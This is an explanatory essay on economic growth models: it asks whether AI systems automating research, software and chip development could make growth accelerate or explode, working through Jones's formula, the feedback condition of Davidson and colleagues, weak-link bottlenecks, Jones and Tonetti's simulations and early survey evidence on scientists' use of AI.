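In second-wave models, growth can continue without a growing population, because a constant population keeps the same number of researchers on each product. The table compares the three kinds of model when A initially grows by 1% a year.

| Population | Semi-endogenous, β = 3 | Romer | Second-wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1% a year | Growth of A settles at 0.33% | Growth accelerates | Growth stays at 1% |
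| Constant | Growth fades towards zero | Growth stays at 1% | Growth stays at 1% |
| Shrinks 1% a year | A ends up 59% higher | A ends up 170% higher | Depends on the number of products |

If the number of products falls as fast as the population, the number of researchers per product stays constant and each remaining product keeps improving, though consumers have fewer products to choose from. If all the products stay on the market, research per product dwindles and quality approaches a ceiling, as in Romer's model.

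Population growth contributes almost exactly as much to past growth in the product-replacement model by Aghion and colleagues as in Jones's accounting, about a sixth of the 2% a year. In Aghion's model, the rest of the growth would continue with a constant population, but Jones expects it to run out.

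## What happens to growth if AI does the research

The semi-endogenous idea production function does not require researchers to be human. If AI systems could do research, their number could grow as fast as companies built chips to run them, even if the human population were shrinking. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes this as letting capital "self-replicate", because machines help produce the output that pays for more machines.

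Falling research productivity makes the supply of human researchers the limit on long-run growth, so AI systems that could replace them would matter a great deal. But they would also find new ideas harder and harder to come by, as people do.

Suppose AI does all the research that improves AI, and systems that are twice as good do twice as much research. Whether progress speeds up or slows down then depends on whether β is below or above 1. With a β of 3.1, Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy, each doubling in quality would multiply the research needed to keep the same pace by 8.6. The better systems would supply only twice as much, so progress would slow down. With a β of 0.2, their estimate for chips, keeping the same pace after each doubling would take only 15% more research, so progress would speed up.

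### Jones's automation formula

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treated AI as the latest form of automation. In their model, production and research each consist of many tasks, and machines take over a growing share of them. Growth can accelerate without limit if machines take over every task in both, but a few tasks that still need people can prevent this.

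Jones uses the same approach in his 2023 slides to show how automated research changes long-run growth. If machines do a share f of research tasks and people do the rest, the idea production function becomes

Ȧ/A = θK^f S^(1−f) A^(−β)

K is the capital that does research, such as computers and laboratory equipment. For A to grow at a constant rate g, growth in K and S has to make up exactly for falling research productivity. The number of human researchers grows at the rate of population, n, so

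βg = f × (growth rate of K) + (1 − f)n

If income per person rises in proportion to A, total output grows at g + n. If research capital grows as fast as output, it also grows at g + n. Then

βg = f(g + n) + (1 − f)n = fg + n

g = n/(β − f)

When f is zero, long-run growth is n/β, as before. As f approaches β, growth rises without limit. Jones describes f = β as a singularity, or at least a point at which people and machines would quickly discover all possible ideas.

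With a β of 3.1, f can never get that high, because machines cannot do more than 100% of research. If population grows by 1% a year, automating all research raises long-run growth only from 0.32% to 0.48%. With a constant population, growth would still fade away. Jones wonders why 150 years of automation, including laboratory instruments, computers and the web, have not stopped growth from slowing. Part of the answer may be that, under his formula, automating even half of all research would raise long-run growth by only 0.06 percentage points.

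The formula assumes that f has stopped changing, but growth could be faster while machines are still taking over tasks. It also uses the same β for all research, although β is far lower for research on the chips that AI runs on.

### Feedback through chips, software and output

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, give each kind of research its own β and let progress in one field help the others. Growth explodes in their model if

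fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

The letters Y, S, H and A stand for goods production, software research, hardware research and general research. Each f is the share of a sector's tasks that AI does, and 1 − α is labour's share of income.

To see where the condition comes from, suppose the amount of work AI can do rises by 1%. Software research then rises by fS percent, which eventually makes software fS/βS percent better. Chips improve by fH/βH percent in the same way. Output rises by fY percent once firms have added matching equipment. General technology improves by fA/βA percent, which raises output by a further fA/(βA(1 − α)) percent once firms have added the extra equipment it makes worthwhile. The higher output pays for more chips.

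Better software, better chips and more chips all increase the amount of work AI can do. If a 1% increase in that work leads, through all three together, to a further increase of more than 1%, growth accelerates. If the further increase is less than 1%, each round is smaller than the last.

The table uses a β of 3.1 for general research, 0.2 for hardware and about 1 for software, with labour receiving two thirds of income.

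| Sector | β | Feedback if AI does everything | Share that AI must do to reach 1 by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods production | | 1.00 | 100% |
| Software research | 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 5.00 | 20% |
| General research | 3.1 | 0.48 | Not possible |

The four feedbacks add up to 7.48, so automating just over 13% of tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth. Automating more than 20% of tasks in hardware research is also enough, even if nothing else is automated. Automating all general research is not enough by itself, which agrees with Jones's formula. But if AI also did all the work in goods production, the total would be 1.48 and growth would explode, as Aghion, Jones and Jones had found.

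Davidson and colleagues also simulated what would happen if AI did all software research and 5% of the work in the other sectors. Output became infinite within six years. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the result means that growth would keep accelerating until it met a limit that the model leaves out.

### The weight on two estimates

Two thirds of the total feedback comes from hardware, so the 13% threshold depends heavily on the estimate of β for hardware. If that β were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the threshold would be 20%. If chips were as hard to improve as the rest of the economy, it would be 36%.

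The estimate of β does not depend much on whose research Bloom and colleagues counted. It is roughly 0.14 with their narrowest industry-wide measure and roughly 0.22 with their broadest. But they measured the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, whereas an AI company cares about how much computation it can buy for a dollar. Chip research may also have benefited from discoveries in other fields, and AI that did only chip research would not supply those. Transistors also cannot shrink forever, so β could be much higher in future than it was during those four decades.

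The software estimate comes from chess engines. Chess suits the measurement because ratings track playing strength over decades, and programmers can test a new idea cheaply by letting two versions play each other. Research on large AI models could have a very different β, since it often needs expensive experiments and its results are harder to compare.

A fairly small error in β could change the result. In the simulation with all software research automated, the feedbacks add up to 1.32. If β for software were 1.5 instead of 1, they would add up to 0.99, and growth would not explode. The condition is therefore more useful for identifying which numbers matter than for predicting an explosion.

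### Weak links

As stated above, the condition assumes that better machines keep adding to output at the same rate, even if people get no better at the tasks they still do. That assumption fails if tasks are weak links. Jones observes that computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the idea of weak links to a laboratory with a fixed budget. A small percentage increase in machines' productivity speeds up research by that percentage multiplied by machines' share of the budget. A laboratory that spends 20% of its money on machines would therefore speed up by about 2% if they became 10% more productive. As machines get better, the laboratory spends a smaller share on them, so further improvements speed up research less. Automating more tasks raises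 that share again.

AI can still speed up research a lot when tasks are weak links. Economists measure how easily one task can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, and tasks are weak links when it is below 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, Benjamin Jones's formula implies that if perfect machines did half of all research tasks and people all moved to the other half, research would be four times as fast as with people alone on the same budget. If this happened in all research and β is 3.1, A would eventually end up 56% higher.

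With weak links, the feedback from automation depends on machines' share of spending rather than their share of tasks, and the two can differ greatly. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that machines' share of tasks in American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Over the same period, capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%.

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, and at this elasticity, even infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 1%. Half of the work that people are now paid to do accounts for a third of GDP, and infinitely productive machines doing that work would raise GDP by less than 20%. But this result is very sensitive to the elasticity. At 0.5, the same machines would raise GDP by 50%, and at 0.75, they would more than triple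 it.

These calculations keep the set of automated tasks fixed. In the full model, new ideas improve machines, firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person, and the extra output pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti take β from Bloom and colleagues, rounded to 3. They then simulate two futures, starting in 2020:

| | AI continues past automation | All machines improve as fast as computers |
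|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people, points a year | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Growth of income per person in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2040 | 2.2% | 9.6% |
| Income in 2060 | 13% above its old trend | Infinite, unless some essential tasks always need people |

An earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti from January 2026 put income 4% above trend after 20 years and 19% above after 40. The March version changed these forecasts only slightly. In the January draft, growth eventually exploded even if AI merely continued the historical pattern of automation, whereas in the March version it levels off at 19% a year in the distant future.

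That forecast is less certain than its stability suggests. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. In the January draft, adding a one-time 25% increase in research productivity from AI to past trends raised the gain after 20 years from 4% to 22%.

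The scenario with fast machines starts at twice the actual U.S. growth rate, so its dates are a poor guide to when an acceleration would begin. It still shows that weak links can slow an explosion without preventing it. In his talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) summed up his view as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" In his newer simulation of the same scenario, growth reached 13% by 2040.

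### How fast automation spreads

Davidson and colleagues answer that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough. As machines improve, the tasks they already do matter less, but machines matter more again when they take over new tasks. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines have taken over the last weak links.

The two models are closer on research productivity than their forecasts suggest. Jones and Tonetti use a β of 3 for ideas in general, but each idea improves machines by much more than 1%. In their scenario with fast machines, the equivalent β for machines is about 0.3, not far from the estimate for chips. Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore about how quickly machines will take over tasks and how much the tasks they haven't taken over will hold back the rest.

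Past automation is a limited guide to how quickly AI could automate research. Jones cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. But software that can do research might spread faster than a machine that has to drive safely on every street. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post on the paper by Jones and Tonetti, Bayesian Investor expects automation much sooner than they do and therefore puts growth in 2040 at 30% or more.

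### If second-wave models are right

All these forecasts assume semi-endogenous growth. If AI researchers instead spread out over more products, as people do in second-wave models, they would add variety, but their research would not produce a lasting acceleration in growth.

If AI researchers concentrate on existing products instead, the outcome depends on how second-wave theorists deal with their theory's implication that banning products would raise growth. One solution is to assume that extra researchers on the same product add very little. Even an enormous number of AI researchers could then improve each product only up to some maximum rate.

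Growth could still accelerate if robots built more robots. For example, suppose the number of robots grows by 10% a year, and the process of making them becomes 5% more efficient each year. Their growth rate would reach 20% after 14 years and 40% after 28. It would keep rising, but output would not become infinite in finite time, which can happen in the semi-endogenous case.

The other solution is to accept that the economy wastes most of its research on needless variety, because each inventor wants a separate monopoly. AI researchers could then speed up growth enormously by working together on fewer products, even if they were no better or more numerous than human researchers. This solution seems much less likely, since governments and large firms could have made human researchers do the same long ago.

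### Early evidence

Scientists already use AI heavily. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and several universities, surveyed more than 600 scientists and analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. On average, they reported saving almost seven hours a week and spent most of that time on more research.

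If a scientist can now do 45 hours of work in 38, research effort has in effect risen by about 18%. If all researchers gained as much and β is 3.1, A would eventually be about 6% higher. That would be a large benefit from saving a few hours a week, but it would not raise growth permanently. The estimate also assumes that a shortage of ideas limits growth, which Fort and colleagues question.

Codreanu and colleagues also found signs of weak links. AI speeds up computation and writing, but scientists report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and spend much of their time checking AI output. The bottleneck has moved towards physical experiments and validation. Scientists also report a shift towards safer questions, which could make the additional research less valuable.

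The scientists estimated the time savings themselves, and people are often bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, raised this problem in its review of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

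METR has also assessed how much AI was accelerating research and development at Anthropic in October 2026. Even if AI doubled the pace of progress at such a company, growth would not necessarily explode, because in semi-endogenous models a one-time increase in research raises growth only temporarily. If software normally doubles in quality every year and β is 1, half of the increase in growth from a one-time doubling of research disappears within about seven months. To keep improving its software twice as fast for years, the company would need its total research effort, human and automated, to grow twice as fast as before.
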